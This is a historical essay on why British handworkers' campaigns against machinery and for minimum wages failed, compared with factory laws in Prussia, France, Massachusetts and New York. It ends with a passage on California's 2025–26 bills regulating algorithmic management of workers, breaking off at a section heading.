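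The croppers had some law on their side. A statute of the 1550s prohibited gig mills, and one of 1563 required workers to serve an apprenticeship. Many small Yorkshire clothiers, who made cloth at home with their families and a few hired men, also wanted Parliament to enforce old statutes because they feared that factories would ruin them.

A House of Commons select committee considered these demands in 1806. Its *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* said the clothiers had nothing to fear. Yorkshire's output of broad cloth had risen from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805, while the newer factories made no more than 8,000 pieces a year. The committee added that even if the factories had been spreading, the law should not have stopped them, appealing to "the right of every man to employ the capital he inherits".

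If one man with a frame could replace four, broad cloth output had to quadruple to keep all the croppers at work, but it had grown by only 58 per cent in thirteen years. *The Industrial Revolution* also points out that the shearing frame was a new invention, so the old ban on gig mills did not cover it. Full enforcement of the ban would therefore have stopped only the gig mills.

Parliament suspended the old woollen statutes and then repealed them through the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809*, which the Tory MP George Rose introduced. The repeal left the croppers with no law to appeal to.

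### Machine-breaking and its repression

In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began to smash knitting frames in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. They were mostly protesting against low pay and shoddy goods rather than new machinery. The Yorkshire croppers who took up Ludd's name in 1812 did want to destroy the machines that were replacing them. They broke shearing frames in small workshops and then attacked large mills.

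The government sent thousands of troops to the disturbed counties, and Parliament made breaking a knitting frame a capital offence. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men, three of them for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall. Even without the violence, croppers were easy to portray as undeserving. A contemporary description in Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers* says that a good cropper earned high wages, but describes most of them as "idle and dissolute" and attributes the invention of the machines to their unreliability.

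The largest wave of machine-breaking came in the countryside. Farm labourers had earned up to half their winter income by threshing grain by hand, and threshing machines were taking this work away. From August 1830 they set fires and smashed machines in the name of "Captain Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

Caprettini and Voth searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for evidence of which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without. This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew mainly on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter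 soil had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, but no more unrest than other parishes before then.

This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots, as long as light soil did not provoke unrest in some other way. The estimate of more than six extra riots per machine is less reliable. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had appeared in the advertisements, so each machine in the data probably represents several others.

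The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work. Caprettini and Voth consider this result only suggestive.

The rioters won no law against threshing machines. The courts sentenced 252 of them to death, and 19 were executed. The riots may still have discouraged some farmers from buying machines. Voth and Caprettini reported in a 2017 working paper that adoption of new technology slowed in the affected areas, but the published article of the same title does not include this result.

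### The weavers' numbers and wages

Handloom weavers at first gained from machinery, because the spinning machines of the late eighteenth century produced cheap yarn that needed weaving. At the best rates a weaver could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people crowded into it.

The table uses figures that Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, collected from earlier historians.

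| Year | Cotton handloom weavers | Average weekly earnings | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | No figure | None in large-scale use |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s. | Very few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | No figure | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s. 3d. | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 6s. 3d. | No figure |
| 1833–34 | 200,000 to 250,000 | No figure | At least 100,000 |

Factory workers in cotton earned about 10 shillings a week in both 1806 and 1820. Over that period, weavers went from earning twice as much to earning a fifth less. The number of weavers fell sharply only in the later 1830s, and by 1840 there were about 100,000 fewer.

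Acemoglu and Johnson present the weavers as workers displaced by automation. That description fits the years after 1820 much better than the years before. In 1834 an MP estimated that one person at a power loom did the work of three handloom weavers. At that rate, all the power looms of 1820 did the work of some 42,000 weavers, less than a fifth of the number still working at handlooms. Yet weavers' earnings had already fallen by more than half. The war had closed foreign markets and people had kept entering a trade that already had too many workers, and power looms then made recovery impossible.

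### The campaign for a minimum wage

George Rose proposed a minimum wage bill for cotton weavers in May 1808, a year before he introduced the repeal of the woollen statutes. He told the Commons that he did not believe in the measure and was acting at the weavers' request, with their employers' consent. The elder Sir Robert Peel replied that few employers had consented. According to Hansard, he blamed the weavers' distress on the loss of foreign markets and said that masters would respond to a minimum wage by dismissing workers. No other speaker supported the bill, and Rose withdrew it.

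Peel was probably wrong about some places. A witness that year said the smaller manufacturers of Blackburn had generally petitioned for the minimum and very few had objected, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. But select committees rejected the minimum in 1808 and 1811. The 1811 committee said Parliament should not interfere with a person's "perfect liberty" to sell his work on whatever terms he thought best.

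In May 1834 John Maxwell, a Scottish MP, asked for a new committee. According to Hansard, he said the weavers wanted legal backing for prices agreed by a majority of manufacturers and weavers. Paisley had operated such an agreement for more than a year and Glasgow for six months. If an employer broke the agreement, the weavers could only refuse to work for him. Without some control, Maxwell said, one reckless manufacturer could force all the others to cut their rates. In one recent case the price of weaving a length of cloth had halved in less than two weeks.

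Maxwell got his committee, and in 1835 it recommended a minimum wage. Only 25 of its 67 members were present for the decision, and 15 voted in favour. Fielden drafted a Bill and Maxwell asked the House for permission to introduce it.

According to Hansard, Maxwell told the House that a weaver's weekly earnings had bought 281 pounds of flour in 1797 but only 81 in 1834. The 1797 figure was actually an average of the weights of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat that a weaver could have bought, and potatoes accounted for most of it. A week's earnings in 1797 would have bought about 100 pounds of flour. The mistake exaggerated how well off weavers had been, but nobody in the debate denied that they were now desperately poor.

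Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, opposed the Bill for the government. The committee had blamed machinery, taxes, currency changes, exports of yarn and low profits, and he asked how a minimum wage could cure any of these. He also warned that if Parliament fixed wages in one trade, it would have to fix them in all. The House refused to let the Bill proceed.

In July 1837 the Commons asked for a royal commission. That December, Fielden moved that Parliament should either raise the weavers' wages or relieve them of taxes on necessities. He lost by 73 votes to 11, according to Hansard. Nassau Senior, who had attacked the ten-hours campaign that year, led the commission. It reported between 1839 and 1841 and rejected a minimum wage. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes one commissioner, who wrote that a weaver's best friends were those who would "advise and assist him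 to transfer his labour".

### Ricardo's change of mind

Opponents of the weavers often argued that machinery created as much work as it destroyed. David Ricardo, the leading economist of his day, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* saying he had been mistaken.

He imagined an owner with £20,000 of capital, of which £7,000 was in buildings and tools and £13,000 went on wages. The workers produced food and other necessities worth £15,000 a year, so the owner made a profit of £2,000. One year he set half the workers to build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produced necessities worth £7,500. After taking his usual profit, he had £5,500 left for the next year's wages. He still owned £20,000 of capital, but he could now employ fewer than half as many people.

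An owner was interested only in his profit, so he could gain from a machine even if it reduced total output. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers' distress helped change David Ricardo's mind about machinery. The timing fits, since he entered Parliament in 1819 and served on a committee on poor relief, but they have no statement from him confirming this.

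Ricardo's new view did not lead him to support the weavers' remedy. He thought that owners usually paid for machines gradually out of savings, which softened the harm, and that discouraging machinery would drive capital abroad. He also opposed any legal control of wages.

### Would protection have prolonged a dying trade?

Davies Giddy, an MP who opposed Rose's Bill, made an early version of this argument in 1808. He said that high wages had drawn too many people into weaving and that a guaranteed minimum would encourage parents to bring up their children as weavers.

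In 1835 John Bowring, the MP for Kilmarnock, thought a minimum wage would destroy hand weaving faster by giving an advantage to the power loom. Suppose a merchant could buy a piece of mill cloth for 10 shillings, and the yarn and other expenses for a hand-woven piece came to 7 shillings. He would employ a handloom weaver only at 3 shillings a piece or less. If the legal minimum were 4 shillings, he would buy from the mill instead.

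Which of them was right would have depended on the cloth. Bowring's argument was strong for plain cottons, which power looms made well. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that hand weavers kept an advantage in fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion. A minimum wage could have raised these weavers' earnings for some years, but it might also have attracted the new recruits Giddy feared.

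But low wages did not make people leave the trade either. Between 1806 and 1820 earnings fell by more than half while the number of weavers rose by 56,000. Some weavers disliked factory discipline, but for most of this period there were few other jobs. Charles Hindley told the House of Commons in 1837 that weavers applied to the mills in vain while official agents were bringing in farm labourers under contract.

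The best case against a minimum wage was therefore also a case for helping weavers into other work. Parliament gave them little such help. The Select Committee on Emigration noted in 1827, in a report reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, that power looms were making "gradual but certain progress". In the 1835 debate, an MP named Gillon recalled that Parliament had voted £20 million to compensate slave owners and offered to second a grant of the same size to the weavers, but no minister took up the suggestion.

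Raising the pay of 240,000 weavers from 6s. 3d. a week to a factory worker's 10s. 4d. would have cost about £2.5 million a year. Gillon's figure of £20 million would have covered that for nearly eight years.

### Which differences from the ten-hours movement mattered

| | Cloth finishers | Handloom weavers | Ten-hours movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Small clothiers who wanted other old statutes enforced | A few MPs, mostly radicals and Tories | Clergy, doctors, Tory squires and nearly 200 MPs |
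| Employers in favour | None of those who used the machines | Many small masters in Blackburn; some in Paisley and Glasgow | A few prominent mill owners |
| People to be protected | Well-paid men | Starving families, but mostly as adults making bargains | Children, and later women |
| Cost of the remedy | Owners give up a machine | Higher pay in a huge trade, and perhaps in others | A shorter day in the mills |
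| Enforcement | Fairly easy, since the machines were large | Very hard, with piece rates agreed in scattered cottages | Hard at first, easier once the law fixed the working day |

The weavers failed despite support from employers and sympathy from MPs. They may have had more support from the masters in their own trade than the ten-hours movement had. Even MPs who opposed the weavers praised their patience and accepted that they were suffering.

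The kind of remedy the handworkers wanted mattered much more. A minimum wage would have set the price of adult labour, which most MPs thought Parliament should never do. MPs rejected it in 1808, when there were hardly any power looms to defend, so their objection cannot have been mainly a wish to protect machinery. Bowring said that if Parliament set the weavers' pay, it would then have to set the pay of "every ploughman". A landowner could vote for a ten-hour day in other people's mills at no cost to himself, but a general power to fix wages might be applied to his own farms. Lord George Bentinck, who later voted for the Ten Hours Bill, voted against Fielden's motion in 1837.

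That motion also divided the weavers' possible allies. Free traders said the answer was to repeal the Corn Laws, and the laws' defenders objected. The 11 votes probably understate the weavers' support, since few members attended four days before Christmas and some complained about the motion's wording. Still, even Hindley, who counted the votes on Fielden's side, told the House he strongly objected to a fixed wage.

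The minimum would also have been seriously difficult to enforce. Mark Philips, an MP for Manchester, predicted that when trade was slack the weavers would offer to work for less. They worked at home all over the country, and no inspector could have checked what each was paid. But Parliament had passed the Factory Acts of 1802 and 1819 without effective means of enforcing them, so this difficulty alone would not have stopped a Bill that most members wanted.

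The croppers' demand was easier to enforce but had even less chance of success. They asked Parliament to ban a machine in a growing industry with rising exports, to benefit a small group of well-paid men. The Luddite attacks cannot have caused the croppers' defeat, because Parliament had repealed the statutes two years before the attacks began.

### Shorter hours as a way to share work

Some supporters of the ten-hours movement, such as those at the Leeds meeting of 1831, hoped it would help displaced workers indirectly by "calling into employment many adult males" (quoted in Harbor).

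If a mill cuts its day from twelve hours to ten and everyone works at the same rate, it needs 20 per cent more workers to produce as much as before. In general the extra proportion of workers is

12 / (10 × (1 + *g*)) − 1,

where *g* is the proportional rise in output per hour. If output per hour rises by 10 per cent, the mill needs only 9 per cent more workers. If it rises by 20 per cent, it needs none.

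The campaigners also told owners that rested workers would produce nearly as much in a shorter day. The closer this was to the truth, the fewer jobs the law would create. In Robert Gardner's trial at Preston, the weavers produced as much as before in a day one hour shorter, so he had no need to hire anyone.

Even on the most hopeful assumption, a 20 per cent rise in employment, British textile mills would have added only 84,000 jobs to the roughly 420,000 they had in 1839. Women and young people already made up more than three-quarters of the workforce and would probably have filled most of the new jobs. A handloom weaver was more likely to benefit from his daughter's wages than from a mill job of his own.

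Gillon thought a minimum wage could spread work among the handloom weavers. When piece rates fell, they worked fourteen or sixteen hours a day to make up the loss. The extra cloth glutted the market, which pushed rates down again. With a higher rate, he argued, they could stop earlier and produce less. Similar competition among mill owners had lengthened the factory working day, but a law could limit those hours by stopping the mill's engine at a fixed time. It could not limit the weavers' hours this way because handlooms had no engine.

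## How other countries came to regulate factories

Britain's history alone cannot show whether factory laws needed a coalition like the ten-hours movement. Different people backed the early factory laws in Prussia, France and Massachusetts, and all three at first left enforcement to local authorities or volunteers. New York already had factory inspectors in 1911, when a fire showed how little they could do.

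### Prussia's officials and their allies

Prussia in the 1830s had no national parliament or political parties. Senior civil servants made policy, and any minister whose department had a stake in a proposal could block it. In *Ideas in action*, the sociologist Elisabeth Anderson used the officials' internal letters to trace the 22 years it took to pass a child labour law.

The Prussian chancellor, Karl August von Hardenberg, raised the subject of factory regulation in September 1817, during a slump. He wrote to provincial governors that people raised in a factory could do no other work when the factory had none for them. An adviser who had apparently read Robert Owen drafted the letter, according to *The Military Origins of Labor Protection Legislation in Imperial Germany* (Dörr, Grawe and Obinger, 2020). Most of the governors opposed broad interference in the market, and the last of them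 took two and a half years to reply.

The education minister, Karl von Altenstein, tried next. His 1824 survey found children as young as six working at night. In 1828 he proposed half-days for children aged eight to fourteen, with local commissions of officials, owners and workers to apply the rules. The king had just ordered his ministers to act, but the interior minister, Friedrich von Schuckmann, feared English competition and let the plan lapse. He answered the complaint that factories made boys unfit for the army by saying that Altenstein's academic high schools did the same.

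The plan that succeeded came from Ernst von Bodelschwingh, governor of the Rhineland, Prussia's most industrial province. He feared that unschooled factory children would grow up to riot, so in 1835 he proposed three years of school before factory work and a ten-hour day for children under fourteen. Employers disagreed. The Aachen chamber of commerce wanted stricter rules, while the Eupen chamber said that children with free time would only roam the streets and rip their clothes.

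Bodelschwingh found an ally in Johannes Schuchard, a textile manufacturer who brought his own Bill to the Rhineland's provincial parliament in 1837. Schuchard asked the public to pity children locked in factories from morning to night. He also stood to gain financially, because he gave out work to people in their homes and factories were taking over that trade. A law that covered only factories would burden his competitors and cost him nothing. He fits Yandle's idea of the bootlegger better than the British steam-mill owners do, although we cannot tell from his speeches how far profit motivated him.

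The provincial parliament voted 60 to 9 for a ten-hour limit and petitioned the king. A new interior minister, Gustav von Rochow, took up the cause in 1838 but did not record why. When the king confirmed the law in his *Allerhöchste Kabinetsorder vom 6. April 1839*, he wrote that the Rhineland's representatives had particularly stressed the need for it.

The *Regulativ über die Beschäftigung jugendlicher Arbeiter in Fabriken* barred children under nine from regular work in factories and mines. To work there, anyone under sixteen needed three years of schooling, or a certificate that they could read fluently and had begun to write. They could work at most ten hours a day, though local authorities could allow more in special cases.

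Workers had not asked for the law, and many disliked losing their children's wages. In the Rhenish town of Sieg, parents demonstrated outside the mayor's house. So a government could pass a child labour law without a workers' movement, but a reformer inside it still needed allies. Altenstein failed despite having the king's order, while Bodelschwingh's milder plan won the support of a manufacturer, a provincial parliament and a powerful minister. The comparison is imperfect because Schuckmann had left office by then.

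### How much the army mattered

In 1958 the East German historian Jürgen Kuczynski argued that Prussia wanted healthier "cannon fodder". His main evidence was an 1828 report in which Lieutenant General Heinrich von Horn told the king that industrial districts could not fill their quotas of recruits. Horn mentioned children's night work as an evil, and the king then issued an order to his ministers.

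Anderson rejects this explanation. She points out that reform began a decade before Horn's report, that the ministers did not act on royal orders in 1828 and 1837, and that Rochow stressed military reasons when he presented the finished law to the king. Hardenberg's letter of 1817 weakens her argument from the dates, because it already gave conscription, along with education, as grounds for state intervention. But the ministers' inaction is hard to explain if the army's needs motivated them.

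Dörr and colleagues also think that historians have made too much of the report, which is now lost. The army did not comment on the Bill. Prussia drafted fewer men than it found fit, so it could fill its ranks even if factory work left some men unfit. About 37 per cent of recruits were counted as unfit in both 1831 and 1854, so the law did not visibly reduce that share.

In 1839 the army's needs gave officials a useful argument to put to the king, but there is little sign that those needs produced the law. Military arguments carried more weight later. In 1890 a general from the War Ministry told the Prussian State Council that the factory population was growing weaker, and he supported a ban on factory work for children under fourteen. Other officers thought social policy made men soft.

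### Prussia before and after inspection

An Act of 1853 created the inspectors that the law of 1839 had lacked. It also raised the minimum age to twelve and cut the working day to six hours for children up to fourteen. Dörr and colleagues report that owners protested less than in 1839, partly because new machinery had reduced their need for young workers. At first inspectors worked only in a few industrial districts. In 1878 another Act made inspection compulsory throughout the German Empire and widened the inspectors' powers.

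According to Anderson, there were 31,000 factory children under fourteen in 1846, 22,000 in 1854 and 12,600 in 1858. The number fell by about 4 per cent a year before 1854 and 13 per cent a year afterwards. Inspectors may explain the faster fall, but the same Act also raised the minimum age, and these totals don't show how much each contributed.

A comparison with the Kingdom of Saxony suggests that Prussia's child labour law had some effect even without inspectors. The kingdom had the same technology as the neighbouring Prussian province of Saxony but did not regulate child labour until 1861. In 1846 children made up 13.4 per cent of spinning-mill workers in the kingdom and 5.1 per cent in the province. Some of this gap could come from undercounting in the province, where the law gave owners a reason to hide child workers.

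Adult workers got much less from the Prussian state. Otto von Bismarck, who led its government for most of the period from 1862 to 1890, opposed shorter hours and disliked factory inspection. The officials of 1839 had wanted schooling and order, and there were no organised workers to ask them for anything else.

### France and its unpaid commissions

In France, some of the pressure for regulation came from manufacturers. A report to the industrial society of Mulhouse, a textile town in Alsace, said in 1827 that children in spinning mills usually worked thirteen or fourteen hours a day, the same hours as adults. The doctor Louis-René Villermé quoted it in his report of 1840, which *Les enfants et la fabrique au XIXe siècle* reprints. A later paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives says that the Bill of 1840 grew out of a movement started by the Mulhouse chamber of commerce, and that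 the local councils the government consulted were in favour.

France's law of 22 March 1841 covered workplaces with powered machinery or continuous furnaces, and any other factory with more than twenty workers. It set a minimum age of eight and limited children under twelve to eight hours of work a day. Children from twelve to sixteen could work up to twelve hours.

The French government asked its prefects to set up local commissions to enforce the child labour law of 1841, according to the Archives de Maine-et-Loire's *Le travail des enfants et des filles mineures en Anjou (1841-1892)*. The members were volunteers, like the visitors whom British magistrates appointed under the Act of 1802, and enforcement was similarly patchy. Parents and owners resisted, and in many areas the law changed little.

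The *Loi du 19 mai 1874*, passed 33 years later, introduced paid inspection and raised the minimum working age to twelve, or ten in listed industries. According to Lemercier (2006), it created posts for about fifteen inspectors, who worked alongside the volunteer commissions.

France's child labour law of 1874 had fifteen inspectors, who could not visit many of the country's workshops, and historians have often treated it as a stopgap before a stronger law in 1892. Fiorentino (2017), in *Protéger l'enfant ouvrier*, studied the archives of one inspection district and concluded that the 1874 law was more than a stopgap. That district may not be typical of the other fourteen, but its records are better evidence of the law's effect than the fact that Parliament later replaced it.

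### Massachusetts and the ten-hour day

Massachusetts passed the first American child labour law in 1836, and it took effect the next year. Factories could not employ children under fifteen unless they had attended school for three months in the previous year. As in Prussia, schooling came first, and in 1842 the state limited children under twelve to ten hours of work a day. Whaples, in an encyclopedia article on American child labour, says that laws before 1880 were generally weak and made little provision for enforcement.

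In 1845 women from the Lowell cotton mills in Massachusetts, led by Sarah Bagley, testified for a ten-hour day before a committee of the state legislature. The committee agreed that shorter hours would be better but left workers and employers to settle them, much as Roebuck had urged in the Commons the year before. Massachusetts did not limit women and minors to ten hours a day until 1874, and it set up factory inspection in 1877.

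Britain passed its ten-hour law 27 years before Massachusetts did, when few British mill workers could vote. Most men in Massachusetts could vote, though the women who did much of the mill work could not. Working men's votes alone were evidently not enough to bring the law quickly.

### New York after the Triangle fire

On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Waist Company, a clothing factory in New York City, killed 146 workers. Most were young immigrant women, and a locked door trapped many of them. New York had employed factory inspectors since 1886, but it had few of them, and the state shared responsibility for fire safety with the city.

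That June the legislature created a Factory Investigating Commission. Its chairman, Robert Wagner, and vice-chairman, Alfred Smith, belonged to Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated the city's politics. Its members also included Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, and Mary Dreier of the Women's Trade Union League. Frances Perkins, who worked for a citizens' safety committee, took commissioners into factories to see the conditions.

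The partners had different reasons to cooperate. Unions wanted safer workplaces and more members, reformers wanted to protect women and children, and Tammany wanted the votes of immigrant working men. Wagner and Smith heard the evidence and also led the two houses of the legislature in 1911, so they could take the bills through it themselves. New York's unions had a seat on the commission, whereas the Short Time Committees had boycotted Britain's 1833 commission.

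In 1912 the legislature limited most women in factories to 54 hours a week, after supporters accepted an exemption for canneries. Over the next two years it passed many more laws on fire safety, sanitation and working hours, and enlarged the state labour department. The fire explains the timing, but the partners were also building on earlier organising. Some 20,000 shirtwaist makers had struck in the winter of 1909–10, with help from Dreier's league.

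### Did American laws reduce child labour?

According to Whaples, the share of American boys aged 10 to 15 who were at work fell from 32.5 per cent in 1880 to 6.4 per cent in 1930. The share of girls fell from 12.2 to 2.9 per cent. Most states passed child labour laws in the same period, but rising incomes and new machinery could also have caused the fall.

Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, tried to separate these causes with census data from 1880, 1900 and 1910. Many states had set a minimum age of fourteen for factory work. Such a law should affect thirteen-year-olds but not fourteen-year-olds, so Moehling compared how employment changed at the two ages. She then made the same comparison in states without the law, to allow for anything else that affected the younger children differently. The figures below are invented to show the method.

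| Percentage at work | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with the law, age 13 | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| States with the law, age 14 | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| States without it, age 13 | 13 | 9 | −4 |
| States without it, age 14 | 21 | 18 | −3 |

In the states that passed the law, the share of thirteen-year-olds who worked fell by 6 percentage points, 2 points more than the share of fourteen-year-olds. In the other states, it fell by 1 point more than the share of fourteen-year-olds. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between these two gaps, or 1 point of the 6-point fall.

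Moehling found that minimum-age laws contributed relatively little to the long decline in child labour. Part of the reason is that about 70 per cent of working boys were in agriculture in 1880, according to Whaples's figures, and a minimum age for factories did not apply to them.

Her result is less secure for the later laws. Clay, Lingwall and Stephens, in *Compulsory Attendance Laws and Nineteenth Century Schooling*, note that she had only small census samples, in which a modest effect is easy to miss. Her data also stop in 1910. The share of boys at work fell by 6 percentage points between 1880 and 1900, but by nearly 20 between 1900 and 1930.

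In *Regulating Child Labor*, Russo and Feigenbaum (2020) used complete census records up to 1930 and found that child labor laws had large effects. The effects were largest in the biggest cities and for the children of immigrants, while the results for Black children and rural white children were mixed.

Better enforcement may account for part of the difference. Florence Kelley, the Illinois factory inspector, reported in the 1890s that she could not stop illegal child labour from growing. American inspectors, like Leonard Horner in Britain, had trouble establishing children's ages. From the end of that decade, states began to require proof of age, and Clay and colleagues cite some evidence that these laws restricted child labour in practice. States that registered births also went on to have less under-age work.

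State laws also exposed employers to competition from states without them. In 1900 most of the South had no minimum age for factory work. Congress tried to fix this in 1916 by banning interstate trade in goods made by young children, but the Supreme Court struck the law down two years later. Congress did not set a lasting national limit on child labor until 1938.

### What the comparison can support

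| Case | Initiator | Main allies | Trigger | Inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1839 | Senior officials | A manufacturer, the Rhineland parliament and, later, the interior minister | Worry about schooling and unrest | None at first; inspectors from 1853, compulsory from 1878 | Fewer factory children, with the fastest fall after 1853 |
| France, 1841 | Mulhouse manufacturers | Local councils | Reports of very long hours | Unpaid commissions; paid inspectors from 1874 | Little change in many areas before 1874 |
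| Massachusetts, 1836–74 | School reformers, then mill workers | Labour reformers | Factory children out of school; ten-hour petitions | Weak until 1877 | Weak child labour laws; a late ten-hour law |
| New York, 1911–14 | Reformers and unions | Tammany politicians | The Triangle fire | Inspectors since 1886, strengthened after the fire | Many safety laws and a 54-hour week for most women in factories |

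Prussia passed a factory law without a popular movement, so such a movement was not necessary. Coalitions may still have made a difference, and Bodelschwingh's success suggests that even a small one helped.

The table cannot show how often coalitions succeed, because it includes only governments that passed a law. A fair test would also need places where reformers tried and lost. Baden, in south-western Germany, would be a useful case. In April 1837 the Catholic politician Franz Josef von Buß put a broad plan for protecting workers before its parliament, which never voted on it, although Baden did pass a child labour law in 1840.

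The evidence on inspection is also mixed. Every government in the table eventually appointed paid inspectors or strengthened the ones it had, which suggests that it was dissatisfied with the earlier arrangements. But governments often changed the age limits or other rules at about the same time, so the later results can't be attributed to the inspectors alone.

Britain also influenced these governments. Schuckmann wanted to see how the British Act of 1819 turned out before considering a Prussian law, and the officials who drafted the law of 1839 took care not to make it stricter than the British Act of 1833. Britain was Prussia's strongest competitor, and because it had already accepted limits on child labour, the officials could more easily answer manufacturers who warned of ruin. Prussia passed its law without a ten-hours movement of its own, but it may have benefited from the British one.

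## Laws on AI in the workplace and who enforces them

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. In a cotton mill, the engine set the pace and an overlooker watched the workers. A single software system can now set the pace, monitor the workers and recommend whom to dismiss.

### How software manages people

*SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes several products for managing and monitoring workers. In hotels, Amadeus HotSOS sends housekeepers instructions in real time and reorders their tasks as guests arrive or make requests. Software like this can set the pace of work without a stated quota, because it controls when the next task arrives. WorkTime monitors office workers' computers and ranks them by productivity and distraction. Another product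 combines staff surveys with personnel data to flag groups or sites that might unionise.

Monitoring at work can lead to discipline. A camera, scanner or phone records what a worker does, and software turns the record into a score. If the score is too low, the software alerts a manager or, on some gig platforms, suspends the worker's account. A mistake in the record carries through to the decision. One company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. Some lost bonuses as a result.

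The best international figures come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, published in 2025. About 90 per cent of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. A simple scheduling program counts as much as a system that recommends dismissals, so the figures measure how common the tools are but not how much power they have.

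California's unions cited a more alarming 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that helps people write CVs. It found that 60 per cent of managers used AI for important decisions about staff, and that 20 per cent of those managers, or 12 per cent of all managers, let it decide without human input. These figures may include managers who only asked a chatbot for advice, so they are weak evidence about dedicated management software.

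There is less evidence about harm. The unions and their allies said that speed quotas in Amazon warehouses had made workers skip bathroom breaks and safety measures. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1883* (2026) lists injuries from unsafe speeds, discrimination and lower pay among the documented harms of workplace AI, but doesn't say how often they occur. It is also hard to separate harm caused by the software from harm caused by targets that a human manager might have set anyway.

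### The veto and the second campaign

In September 2025 the California legislature passed SB 7, Democratic senator Jerry McNerney's bill on automated decisions at work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. He agreed that automated decision systems could harm workers, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even harmless tools. He also thought employers should be free to use customer ratings to reward good staff. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2025), thanked him and offered to work on "a thoughtful, targeted approach".

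The unions tried again in 2026, Newsom's last full year as governor. Many people expected him to run for president in 2028, and Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that union leaders from Nevada and other states with early primaries joined the unions' campaign in February. They said he would need to be tougher on AI to win their support. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, doubted that members would want to "walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored the threat to their jobs, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026). The Short Time Committees could never threaten politicians this way, because most of their members had no vote.

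Nurses, teachers, firefighters and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported McNerney's new bill, SB 947. The committee's list of registered supporters includes no employers. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, which included Uber, Lyft, hospitals, grocers and farmers. Cities, counties and school administrators also opposed the bill because it covered public employers too.

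The business groups said they understood the concern about people losing their jobs solely because of an automated tool. But they argued that the bill went much further, covering low-risk software and exposing even the smallest employer to costly lawsuits.

The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 28 to 10. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, along with two bills on surveillance, AB 1883 and AB 1331, and SB 951 on layoff notices. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) notes that this was his last day to act on bills before he leaves office in January. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) called SB 947 the first law of its kind in the country.

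### What changed between the two bills

The table compares the vetoed text, from LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), with the signed one, from GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days before a new system starts; job applicants told too | None |
| List of systems in use | Employer must keep one | None |
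| Customer ratings | Cannot be the only or main input | No limit |
| Discipline or dismissal based mainly on software | A human reviews the output and gathers any other relevant information | A human must corroborate the decision, or the employer cannot use the output |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | May enforce |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

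Both bills prohibit employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. The signed law, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, is stricter in some ways. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules. A worker who cannot see inside the software would find it very hard to prove that the employer relied mainly on it and broke the rules.

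Newsom's veto message explains why McNerney dropped the advance notices and the limit on customer ratings, but not all of the later cuts. The official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the 2026 bill at first let workers sue for damages, covered contractors and required the Labor Commissioner to enforce it. The legislature removed these three provisions before the bill reached Newsom. It also replaced a human reviewer's "independent investigation" with corroboration that can use the same data as the software.

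A small change in wording between SB 7 and SB 947 may matter a great deal to unions. SB 7 would have banned software that predicts whether workers will exercise their legal rights, such as joining a union, or that takes action against them for doing so. SB 947 bans software only if it is used to "predict and take adverse action". Under this clause, an employer can still use software to predict where a union might form, as long as the employer does not punish anyone.

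The unions' pressure may explain why the bill came back so quickly, but it is hard to say how far the threat over 2028 influenced Newsom, because the bill he signed also met his main objections. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) sums up the result.

SB 947 leaves in place separate California Privacy Protection Agency rules under which some workers will still get advance notice. Those rules cover larger businesses and software that makes important decisions with little human involvement. SB 947 also lets cities and counties pass stronger protections and unions waive the law in contracts that give their members other protection from algorithmic management.

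### The two surveillance laws

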